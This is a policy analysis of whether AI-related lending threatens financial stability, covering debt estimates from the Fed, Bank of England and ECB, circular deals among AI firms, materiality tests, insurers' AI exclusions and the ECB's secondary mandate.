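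Revenue has grown quickly since then. The senators put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $20 billion for 2025. Fortune reported in December 2026 that it had reached about $50 billion but had barely changed in the previous two months.

If revenue disappoints, the first companies to fail would probably be the "neoclouds", which rent out computing power for AI and have no older business to support them. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had borrowed more than $14 billion by late 2025. Its market value fell 46% in six weeks that autumn, and the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default rose to about 6.4% of the amount insured. The same insurance on Microsoft's debt cost 0.34%, so investors were already distinguishing between weak and strong borrowers.

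A default by CoreWeave would hurt its lenders, which include private credit funds and buyers of junk bonds, and the funds' own borrowing could make the damage worse. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI loans and has borrowed $40 million, and its lender limits its debt to 40% of the value of its assets. If the loans lose a fifth of their value, the fund has to sell about $13 million of assets and repay debt with the proceeds to get back to the limit. Other funds in the same position sell at the same time, which pushes prices down further and causes losses at insurers and banks that own similar assets. Those insurers and banks then lend more cautiously, and a furniture maker with no connection to AI can't renew its credit line.

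A fall in share prices could spread the damage even if nobody defaulted. AI companies made up 40% of the value of the US stock market in 2025, up from 24% in 2022, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. A crash would leave many households poorer, so they would spend less. In its November stability report, the Fed described a similar sequence, in which weak profits lead to a market fall, tighter credit and lower investment. It added that borrowing by hedge funds, at its highest since records began in 2013, could make the downturn worse, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*.

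Circular deals make the danger harder to judge. The chip designer Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also promised that, through 2032, it will pay for computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. OpenAI agreed to rent capacity from CoreWeave and received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares as part of the deal. The senators argued that such arrangements can disguise weak demand and that one company's failure would hurt the others. The Fed pointed out that the arrangements might protect the financial system, since a rich company that has guaranteed a weak one's debts would absorb the losses. In that case, the rich company is taking much more risk than its balance sheet shows.

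### How much AI debt there is, and who holds it

Estimates of AI debt vary widely because they count different things. On November 13, 2026, the Fed examined data center financing in a stability report for the first time. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) gives the report's main figures. The Bank of England published its estimates on November 26. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) covers the Bank's bond forecast, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) covers the Bank's wider measure of what hyperscalers might have to pay.

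| What the figure counts | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private credit loans owed by AI companies | $200 billion | 2025 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Bonds issued by AI companies | $243 billion | 2025 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| AI-related bonds issued by hyperscalers | over $305 billion | 2026 (forecast) | Bank of England, in Morningstar |
| Debt issued for advanced computing | over $680 billion | 2026, to October | Fed, in Lichtenberg |
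| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | over $1.1 trillion | October 2026 | Fed, in Lichtenberg |
| Future leases, contracts and guarantees of seven large technology companies | over $3 trillion | mid-2026 | Fed, in Lichtenberg |
| Hyperscalers' debts and commitments together | just over $4 trillion | 2026 | Bank of England, in EconoTimes |
| Largest US banks' exposure to technology companies, data center developers, related funds and utilities | close to $1 trillion | 2026 | Fed, in Lichtenberg |

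AI companies' borrowing has grown fast on every measure that goes back a few years. They owed private credit funds almost nothing in 2016. They issued $79 billion of bonds in 2023, about a third of what they issued in 2025. The Fed found that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the debt issued in 2026 by nonfinancial companies with strong credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England puts a similar share at only about 8%, but it counts only hyperscalers and compares their debt with that of borrowers worldwide.

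More of the money is coming from bond markets than the senators expected. They cited a forecast that ordinary borrowing such as bonds would supply $200 billion for data centers by 2028, and private credit $800 billion. Hyperscalers alone will probably issue more than $200 billion of bonds in 2026. This is mildly reassuring, since outsiders can follow public bonds more easily than private loans. But the Fed's $680 billion figure leaves out one large category of private deals, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains, so nobody has a reliable total.

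The Fed cautions against comparing the $3 trillion of commitments directly with debt, because the figure is a maximum and is not reduced to reflect how far away some payments are. At 5% interest, a payment of $1 billion due in 15 years is equivalent to about $480 million today. The total includes leases that have not yet begun, "take-or-pay" contracts (under which a customer pays for computing whether or not it uses it), and guarantees of what equipment will be worth when a lease ends. These commitments still matter to lenders. A developer with a weak credit rating can borrow to build a data center because a company like Meta has agreed to rent it, so the safety of the loan depends on that agreement.

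High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies hold much of the riskier debt. Business development companies are investment funds that lend mostly to smaller firms. *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026) reports that some investors are already trying to leave such funds, which are still limiting withdrawals. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that when nobody knows who would bear the losses, a change of mood among investors can turn into a larger sell-off.

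US banks look safer. Their AI exposure of nearly $1 trillion includes large technology companies and electric utilities, most of which would survive an AI bust. A 10% loss, which would be severe for such a mix of borrowers, would be about $100 billion. In its 2025 stress test, the Fed calculated that 22 large banks could lose about $550 billion in a deep recession and still meet their minimum capital requirements. If an AI bust came with a recession, the losses would add up, but these figures give no reason to think that AI loans alone would bring down the big banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported that the Fed still describes the banking system as sound and resilient.

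The euro area has lent less to AI companies. Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB, told two members of the European Parliament on November 6 that holdings of AI-related debt there remain low for now. Lagarde (2026) expects a shock to arrive mainly through falling share prices. In May the ECB simulated a severe global crisis in private credit and found limited direct losses for euro-area financial institutions, but larger indirect ones as prices fell for shares, risky bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies. Insurers and pension funds would suffer most, according to FT Chinese's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) reports that banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could lose money through their close ties to funds and insurers.

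AI overinvestment most plausibly threatens financial stability through institutions other than banks, over which central banks usually have the least authority. In the United States, for example, states regulate life insurers and the SEC oversees business development companies.

### What regulators have done about it

The Fed reported that 87% of the 23 market professionals it surveyed in September and October named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 in the spring. The samples are small, and some respondents were thinking of AI-driven cyberattacks as well as debt.

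Officials have paired their warnings with modest recommendations. The Fed said the links between AI companies, credit markets and private lenders need close monitoring. The ECB compared the boom with the dot-com bubble and suggested that a wave of large share offerings could signal late-stage exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). But its remedies are general. It wants banks to keep their capital buffers and governments to keep their limits on risky borrowing, as EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026) reported. Since May it has also called for a broad set of new rules for funds and other non-bank lenders, according to MLex's *Policy action needed on non-banks amid high financial stability risks, ECB says* (2026).

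Lagarde's letter suggests that she was not seeking to slow AI. The two members of Parliament had asked about competition between AI companies and governments for investors' money. Lagarde answered that governments could best protect themselves by keeping their finances sound. She also recommended joining Europe's separate capital markets, which would help companies raise money for things such as AI infrastructure.

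Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for themselves and not the BIS, warned that excessive optimism could lead to overinvestment and bad loans. They mainly advised central banks to change interest rates gradually as evidence comes in. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the G20 countries, devoted an October 2025 report to how financial firms use AI and how dependent they are on a few suppliers.

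This restraint makes sense because a regulator who wants banks to survive an AI bust can require them to hold more capital or can limit how much they lend to any one borrower. Either measure would protect depositors without requiring the regulator to decide how many data centers should be built.

Yet some regulators are letting banks hold less capital. On the day the Bank of England warned about AI debt, its Financial Policy Committee announced plans to lower some minimum capital requirements for banks while keeping a 13% benchmark for major banks, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). US regulators cut capital requirements in November 2025 and proposed further cuts in March 2026.

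These changes would do little to speed up AI. Suppose regulators lowered the basic capital requirement from 8% to 7.5%. At the funding costs assumed earlier, a bank would save $35,000 a year on a $100 million loan, or 0.035 percentage points. It would also have $500,000 less to absorb losses if the borrower failed. Lower requirements are not necessarily a mistake, since the old ones may have been higher than banks needed, but they make it awkward for the same officials to argue that AI debt is dangerous enough to justify special restrictions.

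### The Senate letter and the AI Bubble Transparency Act

Bessent had announced an AI working group at FSOC's December 2025 meeting, but the senators wanted the council to go beyond monitoring. They asked it to open a formal investigation into AI debt and to work with the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that can compel financial companies to hand over data. They also wanted FSOC to use its powers against any dangers it found.

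The Financial Stability Oversight Council's (FSOC) powers mostly concern lenders. FSOC could not place OpenAI or CoreWeave under Fed supervision, because neither is a financial company under the Dodd-Frank Act. But it can recommend that other regulators tighten the rules for a risky kind of lending, and they must either adopt the recommendation or explain in writing why not. Such a recommendation on data center loans could make borrowing harder for some AI companies, but FSOC would first have to show that the loans endangered the financial system.

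The Treasury did not confirm that it would investigate, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). On June 11, 2026, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, introduced a bill that would require an investigation. The Office of Financial Research would have to collect data from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others about their holdings of AI-related debt and shares. The bill covers investments in chip makers, cloud providers, data centers and companies that develop models. The Financial Stability Oversight Council would publish a report on how an AI shock could spread, then recommend to Congress and the regulators ways to reduce the danger.

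Warren and Blumenthal are in the Senate minority. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

For regulators worried about their mandate, the bill's main value would be a clear instruction from Congress to study AI debt, which would make it harder to accuse them of assigning themselves the task. The bill would not limit lending to any company or authorize regulators to slow AI for safety reasons. Warren said the aim was to identify risks early and prevent another financial crisis, and neither senator cited the dangers of the technology itself as a reason for the bill.

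### Loans go bad when AI disappoints

The main financial danger is that AI will earn less than investors expect. Much of the concern about AI safety, by contrast, is about systems so capable that their developers lose control of them or criminals can use them to do enormous harm. Such systems would probably be very valuable, so the companies that built them could repay their loans, at least until something went badly wrong.

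A regulator concerned with financial stability might relax its rules just as AI became more dangerous. Suppose a bank supervisor expects one in ten data center loans to default and lenders to recover 60% of the money on those that do. The expected loss is 4% of the amount lent. Then a new generation of models proves far more capable than anyone predicted. Demand for computing rises, and the supervisor now expects only one loan in fifty to default. The expected loss falls to 0.8%, which gives the supervisor good reason to lower the capital requirement, although someone who fears powerful AI would want to raise it.

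AI's success can also cause financial losses, though usually outside the AI industry. Aldasoro and colleagues mention that shares in software subscription companies fell in February 2026 because investors thought AI would disrupt their business. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, so rapid progress in AI could lead some of these borrowers to default. A supervisor could respond by requiring more capital against software loans. That would protect lenders but make borrowing more expensive for the software companies AI was already hurting, without slowing AI developers.

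Lagarde gives another example of AI progress without healthy loans. A cheaper open-source model could force AI companies to cut their prices and leave them unable to repay their debts. AI would then be spreading faster, but a supervisor would still have a financial reason to restrict new data center loans. The restriction would mostly affect companies losing to the cheaper model. Users of that model could keep running it on existing computers.

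The two concerns overlap more on cyberattacks. A more capable AI system could help criminals break into a bank, which would clearly be a problem for bank regulators. But regulators can require banks to improve their defenses and keep backup systems without controlling AI developers' borrowing. The law's materiality test determines whether regulators may also count harm that an AI company does to people outside the financial system.

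The size of a financial measure also has to match the size of the expected loss. The owner of the $10 billion data center described earlier expected a return of 29% a year. Under the highest risk weight in the standard international rules, 1,250%, and an 8% capital requirement, a bank would have to fund the entire loan with shareholders' money. If shareholders want 12%, the bank would have to charge at least that much, and the project would still be very profitable. The same risk weight would stop the version of the project that returns 6.4%, but a supervisor would struggle to justify treating an ordinary data center loan as if the bank might lose all of it.

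The argument that "financial stability" could cover an AI catastrophe also has a practical weakness. Extra capital helps a bank withstand defaults only while courts, markets and governments still work, so it would do little after a catastrophe that destroyed them. It would make such a catastrophe less likely only if it slowed or changed AI development, and the argument would then depend on the effect on AI safety, for which the regulator has no mandate.

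### Slowing AI as a side effect

Supporters of financial action can still reply that a measure can be worthwhile without covering every danger. If regulators found that data center loans were riskier than lenders had assumed, they would have reason enough to act, and could accept slower construction as a side effect.

This reply is sound, but the slowdown might be small and would probably affect the wrong companies. Tighter rules on risky debt would hurt neoclouds and small developers most, while hyperscalers could sell bonds to investors that bank rules don't cover. People who want AI slowed for safety reasons can welcome this side effect but can't rely on it to last, since regulators would have to relax the rules if the loans proved safer than expected.

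A financial crash would probably slow AI construction more than any of these rules, but it would badly hurt people who had no part in the boom. The senators noted that state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania had invested in a $7 billion digital infrastructure fund run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm. Workers in other industries would lose their jobs as credit became scarce. AI companies short of cash might also cut research that earns no revenue, including work on safety.

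The length of the slowdown is also hard to predict. The Fed compared the data center boom with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. Many of the companies that laid fiber-optic cable went bankrupt, and others bought the cable cheaply. AI chips lose their value much faster than cable does, so buyers would have less time to benefit, but they could still get a lot of computing power at a discount. The government might also rescue AI companies after a crash, which could leave them with cheaper funding than before. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in late 2025 that the government could "backstop" the company's data center investments, although OpenAI then tried to withdraw the suggestion.

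If regulators prevented a crash, the world could end up with more AI infrastructure. Suppose that without new rules, companies would spend $700 billion on data centers in the first year, $900 billion in the second, and then, after a crash, $300 billion, $200 billion and $200 billion, for a five-year total of $2.3 trillion. If stricter lending rules kept spending at $500 billion a year, the total would be $2.5 trillion. A financial regulator could reasonably call this outcome a success, although it would leave more computing power available to train AI after five years. Construction would still be slower during the boom, which might give governments time to write safety rules.

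## Which harms a financial regulator may count

A loan to an AI developer can lose the lender money, and the technology it funds can hurt people with no connection to the lender. Which of these harms a regulator may consider depends on which count as "material", meaning important enough to report or act on. Under single materiality, a harm counts only if it could cost the company, its lenders or its investors money. Under double materiality, harm the company does to other people or the environment counts too, even if it never costs the company money.

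### Where each test is law

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes reporting standards for countries to adopt, uses single materiality, under which companies report risks that could affect their cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* gives the example of a drinks company that uses a lot of water where water is scarce. The company might have to report that it could lose customers or face a tax on its water. It would not have to report the harm to its neighbors unless that harm could also affect its own finances. According to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026), 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards by July 2026, though some made them voluntary. US securities law has its own test of what matters to investors.

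The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 uses double materiality. Companies must report any social or environmental problem that materially affects them and any material effect their own activities have on people or the environment.

Suppose a developer finds that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the ISSB's standards, the developer would report this if it could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. The potential harm to people would be a sufficient reason to report it under the EU directive. The directive ranks harms by how grave they are, how many people they affect and how hard they would be to repair, and a pandemic would rank near the top on all three.

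Since 2025, EU legislators have sharply reduced the number of companies that must report. They delayed the directive in April 2025, and many of the companies it still covers will not publish their first report until 2028 (Mondaq, *Omnibus I Directive Published*). In 2026, *Directive (EU) 2026/470* limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, and applied the same limits to banks and insurers. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) estimates that the new limits exempt more than 80% of the companies that previously had to report.

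The European Commission also cut about 60% of the data points required by the detailed standards. IPE, a news outlet for pension investors, reported that the Commission kept double materiality despite pressure to adopt the purely financial test. The new standards took effect on November 10, 2026 and apply to financial years from 2027, according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*.

The new limits are a poor fit for AI, because a developer with 900 employees could train a dangerous model and not have to report anything. The largest American developers may still have to report, since the directive covers foreign companies with enough sales in the EU. But the European Commission's amending *Delegated Regulation* (2026) lets companies leave out trade secrets and information whose disclosure would seriously harm their commercial position. These exemptions could cover much of what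 an outsider would want to know about a frontier model.

The directive governs what companies publish, so even a full report would not stop a bank from lending. A bank supervisor's power to set capital requirements comes from the supervisor's own mandate. In both the EU and the United States, a mandate to protect the "safety and soundness" of banks is in effect a single materiality test, under which only risks to the banks themselves count.

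### How climate change passed the narrower test

Supervisors who wanted banks to prepare for climate change therefore had to show how it could cost banks money. *Central Banks and Climate Change*, a legal paper from the International Monetary Fund (Tamez, Weenink and Yoshinaga, 2024), describes two ways. Physical risk comes from extreme weather and slower changes in the climate. A flood, for example, might ruin a factory whose owner still owes the bank money. Transition risk comes from the move to a low-carbon economy, such as when a new carbon tax bankrupts a coal plant.

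Supervisors have also counted litigation risk. In the speech *Come hell or high water*, Elderson (2023), vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, treated climate lawsuits as a danger to banks. A court might order a bank's borrower to pay for environmental damage, or fine the bank itself for exaggerating how green its products are.

None of these includes the damage that a bank's lending does to the climate. If a coal plant's owner repays its loan before any carbon tax takes effect, the bank has lost nothing, although the plant's emissions remain in the atmosphere. Supervisors could still ask banks to look many years ahead. In its 2020 *Guide on climate-related and environmental risks*, the ECB told banks to consider the short, medium and long term.

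The ECB enforced this gradually. In 2022 it ran a climate stress test, reviewed banks' practices and found shortcomings. It then sent each large bank a letter with deadlines for fixing them. Banks that missed the deadlines received binding orders, with a penalty for every day they were late in complying.

The Spanish bank ABANCA had until March 31, 2024 to assess which climate and environmental risks were material to it, and finished 65 days late, according to ESG Post's *ECB fines ABANCA for failure to assess climate and environmental risks*. In November 2025 the ECB (2025) ordered it to pay €187,650, or about €2,900 a day. This was the first such penalty the ECB had disclosed, according to ESG Today's *ECB Fines Spanish Bank ABANCA for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*. In February 2026 the ECB (2026) ordered Crédit Agricole, a much larger French bank, to pay €7,551,050 for a delay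 of 75 days, or about €100,000 a day. The daily amounts differ partly because the ECB takes a bank's turnover into account.

The ECB penalized both banks for failing to assess their risks on time, not for lending to polluters. Either bank could have completed its assessment and continued to make the same loans, which made the policy easier to defend legally. The ECB's power to impose the penalties comes from the 2013 regulation that made it a bank supervisor, so it did not need a climate law. "We always go back to our mandate," said Irene Heemskerk, the head of its climate center, in Insurance Journal's *ECB Amends Bank Capital Reviews to Reflect Extreme Weather Risks* (2025).

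The process was also slow, with five years between the guide and the first penalty. On the same timetable, a guide to AI risk published today would lead to its first penalty at the end of 2031. Years of pressure did not make banks good at this kind of analysis. CETEx's *Banks and climate litigation risk* (2025) found that many European banks called litigation risk material but rarely said which lawsuits they expected. They were also inconsistent in explaining how a lawsuit would lead to the kinds of loss that supervisors measure.

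### Applying the same steps to AI

A supervisor who followed the ECB's example would first ask how AI could cause losses at banks, and how soon. Supervisors plan over fairly short periods. The Fed's annual stress test covers a little over two years and the main EU test covers three, although the climate guide shows that supervisors can ask banks to look further ahead.

Cyberattacks are the easiest case, because the losses would fall on banks directly and could come at any time. The ECB's November 2026 stability review warns of rising cyber threats and of heavy reliance on a small number of outside technology providers. But a bank that refuses to lend to AI developers is as likely to be attacked as one that lends to all of them, so the threat does not justify a higher risk weight on loans to developers. It can justify requiring stronger defenses at banks and overseeing the technology companies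 they rely on. EU supervisors gained that oversight power in January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The law covers a cloud provider or AI company because of the services it sells to financial firms, so it would not reach a dangerous model that no bank uses.

Stranded data centers would also cause losses within a supervisor's planning period. Weak demand or political decisions could strand them, and the political risk is the nearest equivalent of transition risk. If Congress limited the training of new models, a data center built for training could lose most of its tenants. A supervisor could reasonably ask banks to estimate what such a law would cost them.

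But some restrictions on AI would help lenders. A moratorium on new data centers, which the AI Now Institute wants, would limit supply and probably make existing ones more valuable. The argument also applies only to policies that someone else might adopt. A supervisor can prepare banks for a likely law, but one who makes credit expensive to slow AI is making the policy.

Liability claims take longer, since a large case can last for years, but they are the main way harm to outsiders becomes a cost to the developer. If a court orders a developer to compensate the victims of an accident, the developer may be unable to repay its lenders. Shareholders and unsecured lenders could lose everything. A bank with a loan secured by the developer's buildings and chips would be safer, because secured lenders usually get the proceeds of their collateral before victims get anything. Supervisors therefore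 have less reason to worry about liability when a loan has good collateral, even if the borrower is reckless.

Catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, could happen within a supervisor's planning period, unlike most of the damage from global warming. But most of the harm would never appear in a bank's accounts. A developer worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, and probably much less, since the disaster would destroy much of the company's value.

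### What insurers have done about AI liability

Insurers specialize in pricing unlikely losses, so their treatment of AI should be informative. Until recently, many covered AI unintentionally, because a policy written for software errors or data breaches might also have paid when an AI system was at fault. According to *The End of Silent AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now stating what they cover, and more often than not they exclude AI.

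The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the US insurance industry uses. In January 2026 it introduced exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy against claims for injury and damage. The exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to the agents' association Big "I" in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

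Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported a surge in regulatory filings by insurers that want to use them, and quoted a forecast of rapid adoption in most lines of coverage. It may not be clear how many insurers apply them until customers renew their policies. Businesses whose policies exclude AI losses may still have some protection, since cyber, property or directors' insurance can cover certain AI losses, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026).

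An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is weaker evidence of danger than a high premium would be. Insurers have few past AI claims from which to calculate premiums. They may also fear that one fault in a popular model would produce thousands of claims at once, which is far worse for an insurer than the same number of unrelated accidents. Standard policies have excluded war and nuclear accidents for decades for similar reasons.

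The exclusions also mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI. The same wording applies to a shop whose chatbot libels a customer and to a laboratory whose model helps a terrorist, so a supervisor can't learn anything from it about the danger of models helping terrorists in particular.

Lenders have a reason to care whether borrowers are insured, because an uninsured loss stays with the borrower. Suppose a hospital company owes a bank $50 million, and an AI system's mistake leads to a court award of $20 million against the company. Without insurance, the company might default on its loan. A supervisor could tell banks to check whether their borrowers have coverage for AI claims, which would fall well within single materiality. This would make using AI slightly more expensive for some businesses, but would have little effect on how fast developers train new models.

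### A loan whose main danger is to other people

The probabilities in this example are invented. A bank lends an AI developer $1 billion for one year. The developer has a 2% chance of defaulting, in which case the bank loses 40% of the loan. The bank's expected loss is 2% × 40% × $1 billion, or $8 million. The loan also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an AI disaster that does $10 trillion of damage to the rest of the world. That adds an expected loss of $100 million, which falls almost entirely on people other than the bank.

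The disaster would probably stop the developer from repaying, but this barely changes the bank's calculation. Even if the bank lost the whole $1 billion loan, a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster makes the expected loss only $10,000.

A very large bank would also lose money on its other loans, because the disaster would hurt many of its customers. If its share came to 1% of the damage, or $100 billion, its expected cost would be another $1 million. If all lenders, insurers and investment funds together bore 10% of the damage, their expected cost would be $10 million, including the bank's $1 million.

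| Harms counted | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Default on this loan | $8 million |
| Default, plus losses on the same bank's other loans | $9 million |
| Default, plus losses throughout the financial system | $18 million |
| Default, plus all damage to everyone | $108 million |

A supervisor who looks at one loan at a time counts $8 million in expected losses, and one who considers the bank's whole business counts $9 million. A macroprudential regulator, who protects the whole financial system, could argue for $18 million. Only a regulator who applies double materiality, and so also counts the harm a loan helps cause to the outside world, would reach $108 million. If the bank had to charge the developer for the expected loss, the interest rate would include about 0.8 percentage points for it under the narrowest test and 10.8 under the widest. The extra ten points would stop many projects that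 an ordinary capital requirement would not affect.

EU law does not require banks to charge for outside damage in this way, and legislators have practical reasons to hesitate before requiring it. The bank can check its 2% estimate against thousands of earlier loans, but there is no record of AI disasters to check the probability of one against. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected outside damage would be $1 million, and the bank could almost ignore it. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $10 billion, ten times the size of the loan. Officials would be setting the price of credit using a probability on which informed people disagree by a factor of thousands.

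Bank capital rules don't aim to cover a disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. International standards require banks that use their own risk models to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand, and such a disaster is a hundred times less likely than that.

### Whether outside harm eventually reaches lenders

People who want supervisors to keep to single materiality fear that the alternative has no natural limit. Nearly every business harms somebody, so a supervisor who could count all such harm might restrict loans to fast-food chains to protect public health, or to social media companies to protect teenagers. Tamez and colleagues warn that a central bank could lose autonomy and credibility if it acts on climate change with a vague mandate or none.

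Supporters of a wider view reply that the line between the two tests is artificial, because a bank that lends to thousands of companies depends on the health of the whole economy, and one borrower's pollution or negligence eventually causes another to default. The ISSB partly agrees. It builds on the idea that a company's ability to create value for itself is "inextricably linked" to what it does for others, but it decided to require only the information that investors need. The EU recognized in its original reporting standards, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, that a harm to others can become financially material later, but it required companies to report the harm whether or not it did.

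The reply is right that some outside harm comes back, but in the example only a tenth of it does. The supporters' case is stronger for a regulator of the whole system than for any single bank. Each bank can ignore nearly all the damage its own loan might do to other lenders, and if they all do, together they take risks that none of them would want to share. Macroprudential regulation exists partly to correct this. The argument works best for medium-sized disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a region's power grid for weeks. Many companies would miss their loan payments, but banks, courts and markets would still function, and extra capital would help.

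The argument still needs a limit, or it leads to a duty to oversee everything, as the NZ Initiative warned. The ECB's climate work suggests a workable one, since its supervisors asked banks to trace how a flood or a carbon tax could lead to a loss on particular loans. A supervisor could ask the same about the power grid, and might tell banks not to lend too much in one region. It would be much harder to trace a path from one data center loan to an attack by an unknown criminal using an unknown model.

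Legislators could bring more of the harm within single materiality without changing any financial regulator's mandate. If they made developers strictly liable for the damage their models cause, and required them to carry insurance for it, a careless developer would face higher premiums and a greater chance of bankruptcy. Lenders would charge it more, and supervisors could treat the difference as an ordinary credit risk. The insurers now filing exclusions might refuse to sell such policies, and a developer would then have to get coverage from the government or stop. Victims of the largest disasters would still bear most of the damage, because no developer or insurer could pay for it.

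## Secondary objectives and remit letters in Europe and the United Kingdom

Elected politicians can ask a financial regulator to support a wider policy without changing its main goal. The EU treaties give the ECB a secondary objective for this purpose. Britain combines secondary objectives with remit letters, in which the Treasury tells committees at the Bank of England which government policies to take into account. A government that wanted its central bank to help make AI safer might start with these tools, because it would not have to amend a treaty or pass a law.

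### The ECB's duty to support EU policy

Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes price stability the ECB's primary objective. "Without prejudice" to that objective, the ECB "shall support the general economic policies in the Union" to contribute to the aims in Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union. Those aims include balanced growth, full employment, social progress and a high level of environmental protection. *What to Do with the ECB's Secondary Mandate*, by van 't Klooster and de Boer, describes them as so general that it is hard to imagine a policy that would not serve at least one.

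AI safety is not on the list. A lawyer could argue that it falls under the "well-being" of the EU's peoples, which is also in Article 3. But the same article commits the EU to promoting "scientific and technological advance", which an AI company's lawyers would certainly cite in response.

Legal scholars generally agree that the ECB's duty to support the EU's other policies works at least as a tiebreaker. If the ECB has two equally good ways of keeping prices stable, it must choose the one that supports those policies more. Suppose it could lower long-term interest rates by buying either government bonds or corporate bonds, and the corporate bonds would help pay for data centers. If the EU had a policy of slowing AI, the ECB should buy the government bonds. Some scholars go further and say the ECB may use its tools mainly for an economic policy goal, provided that price stability doesn't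 suffer. On this view, it could lend less against data center bonds even if this did nothing to control inflation.

On either reading of the clause, the ECB has to support policies that others have made. This is the main obstacle to using the clause to slow AI, since the EU wants more AI investment. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. A second obstacle is that the clause is about central banking, while the ECB's power over banks' capital comes from the 2013 regulation on bank supervision, which has its own goals. The clause would therefore give a supervisor little help in raising the risk weight on loans to AI developers.

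For two decades the ECB hardly used the clause. Van 't Klooster and de Boer obtained an internal note from January 2002 in which ECB economists argued that stable prices were the best contribution the bank could make to growth and jobs, and even denied that the treaty gave it any secondary objectives. Verfassungsblog's *The ECB Cannot Ignore its Secondary Mandate* (2021) called this neglect illegal. That year the ECB adopted a new strategy that named growth, employment and the environment among the aims it would support. The ECB left out technological advance and didn't explain how it had chosen the aims.

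### Where courts have set the limits

In 2012, during the euro crisis, the ECB offered to buy the bonds of governments that had accepted a rescue program. Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician, and others complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that this was economic policy, which belongs to elected governments. The German judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled for the ECB in 2015. The EU court looked mainly at the purpose of the bond purchases, which was to make the ECB's interest rate decisions work throughout the euro area. It held that helping governments borrow was an indirect effect and did not make the purchases economic policy. In *Weiss*, in 2018, the court used similar reasoning to uphold the ECB's purchases of more than €2 trillion of government bonds.

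Under these rulings, the ECB could defend a measure that slowed data center construction if its purpose was to control inflation. If the purpose was to slow AI, the ECB would have to rely on its secondary objective, and neither ruling settled how much it may do on that basis alone.

The Court of Justice gives the ECB wide discretion over technical choices but requires it to examine all the relevant facts impartially and give adequate reasons. Van 't Klooster and de Boer doubt that the ECB met even this low standard when it picked its secondary objectives in 2021.

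In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused to follow *Weiss* and held that the ECB had exceeded its powers, because it had not shown that it weighed the benefits of its bond purchases against their economic side effects, such as losses to savers and higher property prices. The judges gave the ECB three months to show this; otherwise the Bundesbank would have had to stop taking part. The ECB supplied documents, the German government and parliament said they were satisfied, and the purchases continued. The EU does not accept that a national court can overrule the Court of Justice, so the judgment's legal force is doubtful. Still, the ECB now has reason to expect a challenge whenever a measure has large effects outside monetary policy. To defend a measure meant to slow AI, it would have to weigh the lost investment against a danger that nobody can yet quantify.

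### Climate policy under the clause

The ECB invoked its secondary objective in 2022 when it announced that it would tilt its corporate bond purchases toward companies with better climate performance. These purchases continued until the end of 2024, when the bank stopped replacing maturing bonds under its pandemic program as well.

The ECB's newer measure, the climate factor, applies to collateral. Since June 15, 2026, euro-area central banks have lent banks less against corporate bonds that could lose value in the move to a low-carbon economy. Such bonds make up less than 2% of the collateral that banks pledge, according to Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026). In July the ECB (2026) decided to extend the factor to company loans, by the end of 2027 at the earliest. This extension matters more, because company loans have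 made up as much as 30% of the collateral, according to CETEx's *Climate-related risks and the future of collateral frameworks*.

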